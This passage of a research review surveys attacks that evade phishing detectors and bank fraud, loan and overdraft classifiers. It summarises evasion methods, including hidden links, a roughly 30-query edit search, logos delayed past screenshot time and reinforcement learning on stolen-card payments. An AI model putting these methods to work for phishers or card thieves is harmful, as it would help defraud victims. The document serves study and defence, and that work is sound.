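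Their low-effort attacker can't inspect or query the detector. The attacker knows only some of the features the detector probably uses and guesses at edits, such as replacing the address with a shortened one or adding 50 invisible links to other parts of the same site. They tested 18 detectors, one for each combination of two datasets, three model types and three feature sets (from the address, the HTML, or both), and repeated everything 50 times with different random samples.

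The results varied widely across detectors and datasets. On the DeltaPhish dataset, editing both the address and the HTML cut the detection rate of logistic regression from 86% to 36%, while a random forest and a neural network each fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, Zenodo, logistic regression again did badly, but the neural network lost only a little and the random forest showed no statistically significant loss (p = 0.22). Apruzzese and colleagues call some detectors "immune" on this basis. A non-significant result doesn't prove immunity, although after 50 repetitions any remaining effect is probably small. They summarise the overall damage as 3–10%, which understates the worst cases.

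Sometimes the attacker's guess made phishing pages easier to detect. A random forest that used only the pages' addresses detected 56% of the original DeltaPhish pages but about 84% after the attack. Without feedback from the detector, the attacker can't tell which changes will help a page evade it.

A small average effect can still matter when the attack is free. The APWG counted 3.8 million phishing attacks in 2025. If one more in every hundred got past the detectors, that would be an extra 38,000 a year.

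In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti tried the same trick on eight detectors they had not built, from a 2022 contest run by security companies. The contest gave entrants ten phishing pages and required every altered page to look exactly like the original. Adding 50 hidden links lowered the detectors' confidence that a page was phishing by only 3.4% on average. But two of the detectors lost 17.5%, and one of these fell from 90% confidence to 43% on one page and 49% on another, low enough to classify both as legitimate. The journal article also reports that changing the page and the row together can cut detection from 95% to zero, but this again assumes that the attacker can write to the detector's data.

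### Thirty queries

A phisher who can see the detector's score does far better. In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to change each HTML feature that SpacePhish used without changing the page's appearance or function. Many of these features are simple pattern checks. One looks for hidden elements by searching for two common ways of hiding them, but HTML offers others.

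They added 14 new edits to the existing ones. Their search applies the edits in two phases. It first tries 11 one-time edits, such as rewriting how the page hides an element, and keeps each one that lowers the detector's score. It then runs five rounds of repeatable edits, such as adding internal or external links. In each round it tries five candidates and keeps the best one if it lowers the score. The search therefore makes at most 11 + 5 × 5 = 36 queries.

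The table shows the share of 100 DeltaPhish phishing pages that each model detected when it was set to flag 1% of legitimate pages. In the hidden-links column, the attacker adds 50 hidden links without any feedback.

| Model and features | No attack | Hidden links | Search with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, HTML | 81% | 33% | 0% |
| Neural network, HTML and address | 94% | 93% | 0% |
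| Random forest, HTML | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest, HTML and address | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, HTML | 72% | 51% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, HTML and address | 86% | 77% | 0% |

About 30 queries were enough to reduce the detection rate of all six models to zero. After the 11 one-off edits, most of the models detected fewer than half of the pages. Adjusting the numbers of internal and external links eliminated the remaining detections. Including features of the address gave no lasting protection, even though the search never changed the address.

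The comparison changes how to read the SpacePhish results. A random forest that lost one percentage point to hidden links failed completely against a modest search, so its resistance to hidden links came from the attacker's limited knowledge rather than the model's robustness.

These were research models, though, and Montaruli and colleagues leave tests against commercial detectors to future work. Their edits target one published set of features, and their search needs a numerical score, whereas a browser shows only a warning or nothing. They believe the search could be adapted to work with verdicts alone, and the phishing cost study found that 50 verdicts were usually enough for a low-cost evasion on its table of features. The practicality of such attacks therefore depends largely on whether a phisher can test pages privately. Each test may draw attention if the detector runs on a security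 company's servers, but a phisher can install a copy of a detector that runs inside the browser and query it as often as needed.

### Whether people notice

An altered phishing page that evades the classifier is useless if visitors recognise it as fake. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, trained a random forest that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They altered phishing pages until the forest missed them, by adding small images at the foot of the page, adding typing errors to the text, making the password visible as the visitor types it, or adding a background image. They also collected real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector in July 2022.

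The 470 participants, all in the United States, each judged screenshots of 15 login or home pages of well-known brands. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones, and the other half saw evasive pages.

| Kind of page | Share that participants judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | 86–88% |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Altered: footer images, visible password or background | 50–56% |
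| Altered: typing errors | 85% |
| Real evasive pages from 2022 | 63% |

People recognised 62% of the evasive pages overall, but results varied widely between evasions, so this average doesn't show that every evasion makes a page less convincing. Three of the four laboratory alterations made no significant difference, and people seldom mentioned them even when they correctly called the page phishing. Only about 4% of the 89 comments on pages with an added background mentioned the background.

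Typing errors were the exception, but a phisher might still use them. Suppose the random forest protects everyone who visits a page. An ordinary phishing page evades it 2% of the time and then deceives 49% of visitors, so it deceives about 1% overall. A page with typing errors that is known to evade the forest deceives 15%. If visitors had no detector, the ordinary page would deceive about three times as many of them as the page with typing errors.

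The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so real visitors would probably notice less. They also saw only pictures and couldn't click on anything. People did slightly worse on brands whose sites they visited often, and Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence was the reason.

Participants recognised real phishers' evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages (63% against 51%). Those who recognised the evasive pages pointed to odd wording, layout and missing or strange functions more often than to the logo. The evasive pages may have been badly made, and this could have helped them get past the detector as much as any deliberate trick.

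### Detectors that compare pictures

Some newer detectors ignore most of a page's code and analyze how it looks. They take a screenshot, compare the logo or the whole image with a stored list of brands, and check whether the address belongs to the matching brand. A page that looks like PayPal but sits on another domain is probably phishing. If nothing on the list matches, the detector treats the page as legitimate, because otherwise it would flag every unfamiliar site. A phisher can therefore evade detection by preventing a match, without having to imitate a harmless page.

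In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven such systems on real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They retrained the systems on the same brands to make the comparison fair. The table covers the six systems they ran on all 451,514 pages, using an updated list of logos and screenshots. They measured false alarms on 2,500 archived copies of pages from 100 popular websites.

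| System | What it compares | Phishing pages detected | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logo, with a check for a login form | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logo | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logo | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Stored logos with the whole screenshot | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshot | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole screenshot | 30.3% | 26.4% |

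PhishZoo had the highest detection rate, but it flagged a larger share of legitimate pages than of phishing pages. EMD barely distinguishes phishing pages from legitimate ones. The seventh system, DynaPhish, raised no false alarms but caught only 22% of a sample of 4,190 phishing pages.

Nobody altered these pages for the test, so the misses include both evasion and ordinary failure. Some pages imitated brands that were not on the list. When Ji and colleagues restricted the test to known brands, Phishpedia's detection rate rose to 88.0%. Without the updated logos, its rate on those brands was 74.5%. About half of the 4,190 sampled pages had no form asking for a password or similar details, which PhishIntention requires before it raises an alarm. A phisher may have left out the form to avoid detection or put it on the next page for some other reason.

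Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that phishers mostly used simple methods, such as removing the logo, changing its colour, or writing "FACEBOOK" in capitals instead of lowercase. In a separate test on the pages of 110 brands, the researchers altered the logos in similar ways and also applied computed perturbations that are hard to see. Both weakened the logo-based systems, and perturbations made against one system also worked on others. Systems that compare whole screenshots still detected the pages but had trouble identifying the brand.

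### Chrome's classifier

To detect phishing, Google's Chrome browser has compared a page's address with a blocklist, then scored its address, code and words with logistic regression, then passed a shrunken screenshot to a neural network. Miao, Feng and colleagues tested this neural network in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). They collected 135 real phishing pages that the network detected, then made slight changes to each that were hard for a person to see. The network missed all 135 altered pages. An evasion method that earlier researchers had published against the logistic regression also worked.

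Miao and colleagues had white-box access because the model is part of the browser. It is realistic to assume that any skilled attacker has such access to a detector that runs on the user's own computer, since a company can't give the model to billions of users and keep it secret.

The result covers only the neural network and the logistic regression. Chrome can still block the page once its address is on the blocklist, so the evasion only gains the phisher time. Two fairly light defences let the network catch most of the altered pages again, but those pages were made to fool the old model. An attacker who knows about the defence would be harder to stop.

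Evasion may also have been unnecessary for most phishers. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's *PhishLang* cites an earlier evaluation in which Google's in-browser detector caught only 14% of real phishing pages. If that figure is about right, 86% of pages passed this check without any adversarial change, and Miao and colleagues' 135 pages came from the minority it caught.

### A logo that arrives late

*I can't recognize (yet)*, a 2026 study by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, found that visual detectors can fail because they take their screenshot too early, regardless of how they compare images. If the logo appears after the screenshot, a logo-based detector has nothing to match and treats the page as legitimate. Of the 24 papers on visual detectors that the study reviewed, only three stated how long the system waits before taking its screenshot. All three systems wait about two seconds, while one measurement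 puts the average page load time at 7.2 seconds.

Researchers rebuilt 24 phishing pages on a local server so that images appeared gradually, and took screenshots at different stages. When no more than a quarter of the logo was visible, PhishIntention and Phishpedia missed every page. PhishLLM, a newer system that uses a large language model to help identify the brand, missed about 70%. Its broader knowledge of brands was evidently of limited use when most of the logo was missing.

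VisualPhishNet, which compares the whole screenshot, missed seven pages when the logo was hidden, down from nine when it was visible. Without the logo, it sometimes matched a page to the wrong brand, but it still raised an alarm because the address didn't belong to that brand either. Delaying the background image as well as blurring parts of the page made it miss as many as half the pages.

These figures apply to a screenshot taken at the chosen moment. The attack's success fell roughly linearly as more of the logo appeared. A detector that waits longer or takes several screenshots would force the phisher to delay the logo longer, and visitors generally noticed a difference once a page took more than three seconds to load fully.

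To test whether slow-loading images arouse suspicion, Yuan and colleagues showed 247 people videos of pages loading. Participants said they would trust 72% of the altered pages, though the question described each page as belonging to a "well-known website", which may have encouraged trust. The study shows that slow loading rarely deters people, but not how many would have entered a password.

Incomplete screenshots are also a problem without an attacker. Researchers who had worked with a security company confirmed to Yuan and colleagues that the company runs into similar rendering problems. Yuan and colleagues built a browser extension that warns the user when a page delays its images suspiciously, without contacting any outside service.

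### Language models in the browser

PhishLang, which Saha Roy and Nilizadeh presented in 2026, uses a small language model, MobileBERT, to classify web pages from their source code. It first strips out styling and keeps the parts that tend to reveal a page's purpose, such as forms, links, headings and scripts. A much larger model, Llama 2, was slightly more accurate (97% against 96%) but took 34 seconds per page, compared with 0.39 seconds for MobileBERT.

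Small size matters because PhishLang runs entirely on the user's computer. In a test, its browser extension detected 91.4% of new phishing pages, more than twice as many as the next-best tool. An earlier version that monitored new web addresses for three and a half months identified 25,796 phishing sites, many of which the main blocklists had missed.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also tested PhishLang against 16 kinds of realistic evasion that leave the page's layout unchanged. Most failed against the original detector. To counter the rest, the researchers developed six patches, which changed how PhishLang reads HTML or retrained the model on altered pages. This is a broader test than most detectors receive, but it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for new evasions. PhishLang's code is public, so a phisher could run such a search privately.

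False alarms may be the more immediate problem. In the comparison of language models, MobileBERT had a precision of 95% and a recall of 96% on data with slightly more legitimate pages than phishing pages, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4% of the legitimate pages. At that rate, someone who opens 50 pages a day would see two false warnings and would probably learn to ignore them. The extension may do better on the sites that people usually visit. A stricter threshold would also reduce the warnings, but the extension would then miss more phishing.

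### What real phishers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by university and industry researchers, argues that attackers get past machine learning with simple methods, and that much academic work on evasion studies a threat companies rarely encounter. One of its three cases is a commercial phishing detector that compares how pages look. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The rest that the researchers examined used long-known tricks, such as blurring or stretching a logo or placing a pattern behind it. The 2024 user study used these real evasive pages, and participants recognised them 63% of the time.

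The same paper describes a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. The teams that finished first and third relied on their expertise rather than an attack algorithm. People who know HTML well can guess which patterns a detector looks for, and with a few pages and some feedback they may not need an optimiser. The contest shows that evasion does not require gradients, which is a problem for defenders as well as for the academic research that the paper criticises.

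Its third case is Facebook's defence against spam, in which several layers of rules and models examine accounts, their behaviour and the content they post. A spammer who fools one model with an altered message may still lose the account because it posts too often, so an evaluation that attacks only one model overstates what an attacker gains. Phishers also face several layers of defence, including mail filters, blocklists, browser classifiers and hosting companies that take sites down.

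The layers help less if they miss the same attacks. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks independently, only 0.8% get through all of them. But a new domain with an unfamiliar design is likely to get past a blocklist, a classifier trained on older pages and a list of logos at once, so the share that gets through may be much closer to 20%.

The weak point in the argument about real phishers is that a successful evasion raises no alarm, so it enters the record only if a victim or an investigator reports the page. The July 2022 pages are a particularly poor place to look for sophisticated attacks, because they are the ones that left the detector uncertain. A phisher with a good algorithm would aim for a confident verdict of "legitimate", and such a page would not have been among the 9,000. Even a person who looked at it might not recognise the attack, as the altered pages in the Chrome test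 show.

Attacks on HTML, however, leave traces such as rewritten scripts and dozens of hidden links, which researchers can search for in stored phishing pages. Larger collections have since become available, and the evasions found in them so far are mostly simple. The failures that Ji and colleagues examined came from a far larger set of pages than the commercial detector's 9,000, and mainly involved missing, recoloured or restyled logos and absent login forms. They also found pages whose logos the models mistook for those of legitimate sites, but such a resemblance isn't enough to tell whether the phisher used an algorithm, trial and error or luck.

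The evidence suggests that simple tricks and unfamiliar pages account for most of the known misses, while the number of optimised attacks is unknown. Phishers could beat many detectors by removing a logo, so they had little reason to compute optimised attacks. If detectors close those gaps, a search that needs 30 queries and has published code would take little effort to adopt.

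## Fraud, credit and bank-marketing classifiers

A phisher builds the whole page that a detector examines, but a card thief or a borrower supplies only part of the record. The bank fills in the rest from its own files and from credit bureaus. It also decides how much to tell someone it has turned down.

| System | Who might evade it | What they control | What a refusal tells them | What follows a success |
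|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | A thief with stolen card details | Amount, merchant, time, perhaps the device | That this payment failed; the bank may also block the card | The thief has the goods, and the cardholder may report the payment |
| Loan applications | A borrower who expects a refusal, or a fraudster who won't repay | Amount, purpose, term, stated income | That the application failed, sometimes with reasons | The lender pays out and learns over months or years whether it was right |
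| Overdrafts | An account holder, or someone who has taken over the account | The amount and some of the customer's profile | Little, because an employee may still approve the request | The payment goes through, and the bank waits for repayment |
| Bank marketing | Nobody obvious | Some personal details, such as occupation | Nothing, because the bank simply doesn't call | The client gets a sales call |

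### Thieves with a limited stock of cards

Most black-box attacks assume that the attacker can query a model freely before attacking it. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) explain why this assumption fails for card fraud. Every query is a payment on a stolen card, which costs money to obtain and may be blocked by the bank. The thief can't observe many of the features, such as the recent number of frauds at a shop's payment terminal. Two identical payments can also get different answers because the cards have different histories.

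Even when a payment is approved, the thief can't be sure it escaped detection, because investigators may review it later and block the card. The bank also retrains its model as customers' habits change, so a pattern may stop working while the thief is still learning it.

A large stock of cards would remove most of these difficulties. The thief could use each card once, collect the results before the model changes, and average out the differences between card histories. Lunghi and colleagues leave open how many cards that would take. They also warn against overestimating the threat, because a bank that hardens its model against a rare attack will raise more false alarms or miss more ordinary fraud every day.

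There is little evidence about what thieves actually do. Card testing is a familiar practice in which a criminal makes a small payment with a stolen card, but it mainly shows whether the card still works. The thief learns something about the model only by varying the amount or the merchant and comparing the responses. Lunghi and colleagues describe that kind of probing but don't estimate how common it is.

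*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's past behaviour when they first used a newly stolen card. This suggests that many thieves don't try to make their payments look normal, since imitating the victim is the most obvious way to do so. These thieves either couldn't see the card's history or found that enough payments went through without it. This evidence is somewhat better than the evidence on phishers, because cardholders report payments they don't recognise. A fraud that fooled the model can therefore still enter the bank's data, although a very small payment may go unnoticed.

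### Learning from accepted and refused payments

*FRAUD-RLA* (2025) proposes an attack of the same name. Earlier attacks on bank fraud models required the thief to plant malware on the victim's device and read past transactions, which is much harder than stealing a card number. Transfer from a substitute model, the subject of *Foe for Fraud* (2025), generally needs labelled fraud data that few criminals could get. FRAUD-RLA needs neither past transactions nor labelled data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn a reward. The reward is 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses.

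The method divides a payment into features the thief controls, such as the amount, features the thief knows but can't change, such as the card's brand, and features the thief can't see, such as the card's history. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The thief takes a card and reads off its known features.
2. A small neural network turns these into a normal distribution over the features the thief controls.
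3. The program draws a payment from that distribution and submits it.
4. The program uses the answer to move the distribution toward payments that the bank accepts.

The program learns the spread of the distribution as well as its centre. It tries many kinds of payment when the spread is wide and mostly repeats what has worked when it is narrow. It also learns which values go together, such as a high amount and a luxury shop. The attack has no perturbation budget, because the thief has no original payment to stay close to and nobody inspects the payments that pass.

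The attacks targeted a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that refused any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. The table shows the average share of payments accepted up to each point, using simulated card data. In the last column, the attacker copies the statistics of genuine payments, which requires a sample of them.

| Model and features under the thief's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
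|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, payment details only | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, all features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, payment details only | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

A thief with a stolen card controls only the payment details. In that setting, the forest accepted 28% of the attacks, not far above the 18% of ordinary frauds it missed in a normal test. The neural network accepted 97% of the attacks, although it missed only 19% of ordinary frauds. A bank that compared the two models only on past fraud would have considered them equally good. Surprisingly, the network was easier to fool when the thief controlled fewer features, perhaps because the program then had fewer values to learn.

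Learning on live cards is expensive but could still be profitable. If each attempt uses a new card at $20, the price Kireev and colleagues assumed, 300 attempts cost $6,000. Against the forest, a thief who controls only the payment details would get 72 payments through and break even at about $83 each. Against the neural network, 240 would get through, and the thief would break even at $25 each.

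Lunghi and colleagues trained their detectors on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. In the simulated data, the forest's precision of 95% and recall of 82% imply that it flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments. No bank could refuse that many, so it would set a higher threshold, and more frauds would pass with or without an attack. The forest's resistance to attack is therefore probably overstated.

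Other simplifications favour the attacker. The tests leave out categorical features, limits on how often a card can be used, and delayed decisions by investigators, and the researchers acknowledge that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system. The forest appeared to do worse on CCFD, the real card data, where it accepted 69% of attacks when half the features were fixed and another quarter hidden. But the researchers chose at random which columns the thief could control, and a real thief couldn't set one column without changing the others, because CCFD's columns are mixtures of the original fields.

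### False statements and real changes

A borrower whose stated income rises from $40,000 to $50,000 may have found a better job or may be lying. The borrower's data row and score change the same way in either case, but the lender's risk falls only if the income is real.

Strategic classification is the study of what happens when people change their features in response to a classifier. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as a change that alters the classification but not the true outcome, and improvement as a change that alters both. Attack algorithms usually hold the true class y fixed, so they count both gaming and improvement as evasions.

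People can game a classifier without lying. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who changes how they spend on different credit cards, which doesn't affect their ability to repay. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) notes that FICO scores, the credit scores that many US lenders use, depend on features that applicants can manipulate, such as the number of open bank accounts.

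| Change | Is the record true? | Is the loan safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating income | No | No |
| Moving spending between cards | Yes | No |
| Sharing the account of someone with good credit | Yes | Probably not |
| Asking for a smaller loan | Yes | Usually |
| Paying off debt | Yes | Yes |

Asking for a payslip can expose the overstated income, but none of the other changes leaves a false statement to find.

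Some changes are hard to classify as gaming or improvement. A credit-builder loan is a small loan whose proceeds the lender typically holds until the borrower has made the payments, which gives the borrower a repayment record. That record may reflect a new habit or just the purchase of a better score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) cites a 2020 study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that found mixed results for such loans. Changes in credit utilisation, the share of a credit limit that a borrower uses, are just as ambiguous. A borrower can lower the ratio by paying off debt or by obtaining a higher limit, which leaves the debt unchanged.

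A lender that expects applicants to game their scores can raise its threshold, but this also hurts honest applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* uses 301,536 credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, with 58 as the typical threshold for a prime-rate loan. If applicants can gain five points by opening accounts, and the lender raises the threshold to 63 to compensate, someone with an honest 60 has to game the score too or lose the loan. The paper compares the effects on Black and white borrowers, since one group may easily be able to make changes that the other can't.

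*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) observes that transparency leaves room for strategic behaviour, but that complete opacity can harm even the institution. A borrower who doesn't know that paying off a card would help has less reason to do it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* notes that calling behaviour "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, and that some scholars see such behaviour as a legitimate way for people to exercise control over decisions about them.

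### Evidence of application fraud

People lie on loan applications, but it is hard to establish how many tailor the lie to a classifier. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) treats separating false reports from real changes as a causal problem, and cites a 2017 study of the prevalence of mortgage fraud across US counties. Prevalence studies can show where false applications are common. To detect tailoring, a lender would need a series of attempts, such as applications from one person whose stated income rises after each refusal.

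Most research on credit attacks uses the Lending Club data. SerVal's *Datasets*, the documentation for TabularBench, describes every entry as a loan that the company approved, so refused applicants don't appear. The label records only whether the borrower repaid the loan or the company wrote it off. A fraudster who never meant to repay gets the same label as a borrower who defaulted after losing a job. A model trained on these data therefore predicts default among people who had already passed one screening.

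### An overdraft model at a working bank

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, tested a model in use at BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. The bank had built a random forest of 500 trees to decide whether a payment may overdraw an account, and the model had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. A payment goes through if the model approves it, but if the model recommends refusal, an employee reviews the request and may overrule the model. An attacker who fools the model into approving a request therefore also avoids human review.

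Ghamizi and colleagues treated 16 of the model's 46 features as mutable. The other 30 included totals over time and a risk level assigned by the bank. An existing attack on decision trees changed the model's answer in 75% of cases, but every altered record broke a rule, so none was a valid evasion. The team then wrote an evolutionary search, similar to MOEVA, that also tried to make the overdraft as large as possible. It found valid evasions for 8.45% of the overdrafts, about 13,000 altered requests in all.

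This is far below CAA's success rate on most Lending Club models, but an attack counted as a success only if the transaction exceeded 1,000 currency units. The model also misclassified about one request in five without any attack. A non-disclosure agreement kept the feature names secret, so outsiders can't judge whether a customer could really change all 16.

The bank learns whether an approval was right only when repayment is due, which also delays any correction. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, which draws on later work with the same bank, compares strategies for retraining a model, accounting for delays in labelling and deployment.

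### FraudBench's four ways of running one attack

An existing attack that scored either 75% or zero on the same bank model, depending on whether invalid records counted, raises a general problem for evaluations. FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, makes the treatment of the rules its main subject. It runs the same attack against the same models in four ways:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules, and every altered record counts.
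- **Filtered:** the attack still ignores the rules, and a checker then discards the invalid records.
- **Projected:** the attack repairs the record after every step.
- **Masked:** the attack repairs the record after every step and can move only mutable features.

On the Lending Club loans, the repair recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest number in each one-hot block to 1 and the others to 0. The masked version applies the mask before the repair, so the repair can still update the instalment when the loan amount changes. CCFD has no usable rules and serves as a control.

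The main attack is CAPGD with a budget of 0.1 and ten steps. The unconstrained version doesn't enforce the rules, so its results don't show how CAPGD performs when used as designed. A flip is any change in the model's predicted class, and a feasible flip is one where the altered record also obeys the rules. The table gives averages over three runs on an undefended neural network.

| Data | Version | PR-AUC under attack | Records that obey the rules | Feasible flips | Feasible share of flips |
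|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Unconstrained or filtered | 0.598 | 100% | 0 | – |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.433 | 100% | 0 | – |
| IEEE-CIS | Projected | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 | 47.4% |
| IEEE-CIS | Masked | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 | 100% |
| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 | 0.1% |
| Lending Club | Filtered | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 | 100% |
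| Lending Club | Projected | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 | 73.2% |
| Lending Club | Masked | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 | 100% |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.005 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Sparkov | Filtered | 0.626 | 100% | 0 | – |
| Sparkov | Projected | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 | 100% |
| Sparkov | Masked | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 | 100% |

An evaluator who filtered the Lending Club results would find fewer than four feasible flips and might conclude that the model was safe. With repairs and a mask, the same attack produced 2,832.3 feasible flips within the same budget. Filtering measures how often an attack that ignores the constraints happens to produce a valid record, so it gives little information about what an attacker who accounts for them could do.

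### Why the mask had opposite effects

On the loans, freezing features raised the number of feasible flips from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, but the total number of flips barely changed. The projected version's 2,071.0 feasible flips were 73.2% of its total, which implies about 2,829 flips overall, almost exactly the masked total. The mask eliminated the invalid flips. The repair restores the instalment formula but not every other rule, such as the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. An attack can't break that rule if the account counts are frozen.

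On IEEE-CIS, the same division gives about 198 flips before masking, but only 4.3 remained afterwards. Here the mask removed the features that the attack needed, and PR-AUC under attack recovered to 0.412, close to its original 0.433.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the overlap between the features an attacker can change and those the model relies on. The loan model apparently relies heavily on fields that the mask leaves open, while the payment model relies on fields that it freezes. This explanation is sensible, but the IEEE-CIS mask is partly a result of not knowing what the columns mean. Grover, Li and colleagues, whose Fraud Dataset Benchmark includes these data, note that the meanings of many numeric columns are hidden from the public. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative, and some of the frozen columns may summarise things that a thief can influence, in which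 case 4.3 is too low.

The budget matters at least as much. At 0.1, it doesn't allow categories to change, although researchers often describe them as mutable. A card recorded as (1, 0, 0, 0) can at most become (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the repair then restores the 1 to its original place. The projected and masked attacks therefore can't turn one card type, device or email domain into another. Kireev and colleagues, whose attack could switch categories, got nearly half of the payments in the same dataset past their models for 30 cents or less. FraudBench's low count on IEEE-CIS shows that tiny changes to a few numeric fields rarely work, but FraudBench didn't test cheap changes of category.

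This also explains the results on Sparkov. The unconstrained attack cut PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, largely by creating impossible mixtures of categories. Once the repair restored the categories, PR-AUC stayed at 0.440 or above.

### How far the loan result can be trusted

FraudBench counts a flip whether the attack makes the model class a defaulter as a good payer or a good payer as a defaulter, though no borrower wants the second outcome. The loan test set has about 26,800 records, of which about 5,400 are defaults. If all 2,832 flips were defaulters classed as good payers, the attack would have succeeded for a little over half of the defaulters. If many were good payers classed as defaulters, the threat is smaller, but the count doesn't separate the two.

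The unconstrained, projected and masked attacks all reduced PR-AUC to its minimum on these data, so it can't distinguish between them. With 20% positives, that minimum is about 0.11, which occurs when the model ranks every defaulter as safer than every good payer. The loan model was only modestly better than random before the attack, so its scores for good and bad borrowers were probably close enough together for a small perturbation to reverse their order.

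The budget limits the change in each numeric feature to a tenth of its standard deviation, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure money either. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $9,000, a borrower could change the request by up to $900, which would cost little. Changing a bureau record by the same fraction of its standard deviation might be impossible, however much the borrower paid.

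It therefore matters which features the mask freezes. Zeng and colleagues assume the borrower can't change bureau records or the lender's internal fields, but their paper doesn't list every frozen feature or say whether the interest rate is one of them. The lender sets the rate, normally from its own estimate of the risk, so the rate should be among the most informative features in the data. If the attack can lower it, the repair will calculate a matching instalment, and the record will pass every rule even though no borrower could produce it. SerVal avoids this uncertainty in TabularBench's version of the same data by treating 19 features under Lending Club's control as immutable. Until someone repeats FraudBench's masked test with the rate explicitly frozen, the 2,832.3 figure is best read as evidence about the evaluation method rather than as an estimate of what borrowers could achieve.

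Three runs are enough to establish the large differences. On IEEE-CIS, the masked average of 4.3 flips per run comes from 13 flips in total, compared with 281 without the mask, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap. On Sparkov, the averages of 17.0 and 13.0 come from totals of 51 and 39 flips, a difference that may be due to chance. On CCFD, the fall in PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 is well within the noise, since the standard deviation under attack was 0.262.

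### Which model looks safest

CAPGD needs gradients, so FraudBench uses Square Attack, a random search, to compare the neural network with XGBoost and with an ensemble that averages those two models and a logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC under Square Attack.

| Data | Version | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
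| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Lending Club | Filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | Filtered | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost is the worst model without filtering and the best with it. Zeng and colleagues correctly conclude that the choice of protocol can change which model a bank would select, but the filtered figures seem to measure mostly performance on unaltered data rather than robustness. The paper says these figures cover only the valid altered records. Under CAPGD, almost no altered record on IEEE-CIS or Sparkov was valid, which would have left almost nothing to rank, yet the filtered PR-AUC equals the model's PR-AUC before any attack. The evaluation probably puts the original record back whenever the altered one fails the check.

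FraudBench also did not test XGBoost against a projected or masked attack, although it is the kind of model a bank is most likely to use. XGBoost may be less robust than it appears. On CCFD, it kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 in a partial test with HopSkipJump, another black-box attack. HopSkipJump usually has no fixed budget, so it may have made much larger changes, but Square Attack may also have missed evasions.

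### What bank-marketing data can show

The bank-marketing model predicts whether a client will buy a bank product, so that the bank knows whom to phone. Clients have little reason to disguise anything, because they can decline an unwanted call or ask for the product themselves. The bank itself also records some of the most useful features, such as how often it contacted the client before and the outcome of the last campaign.

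Classification errors also cost the bank little. It wastes a phone call if the classifier mistakes an uninterested client for a buyer, and may lose a sale if the classifier misses a likely buyer. Empulse, a software library that includes a version of this dataset, calculates the cost of these errors from the price of a contact, set to 1 by default, and the interest on the deposit.

Ben-Tov and colleagues count any misclassification as a success. About 5,200 of the 45,000 clients bought the product, so most attacked records belong to people who didn't, and a typical success makes the model classify a non-buyer as a buyer. The attack may also change the bank's own contact history. Their formula for the success rate includes records that the model had wrong before the attack. The neural network's accuracy was 89.0%, so this could apply to about one record in nine. A model that always predicted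 "no" would be right about 88% of the time, so the network was only slightly more accurate than that.

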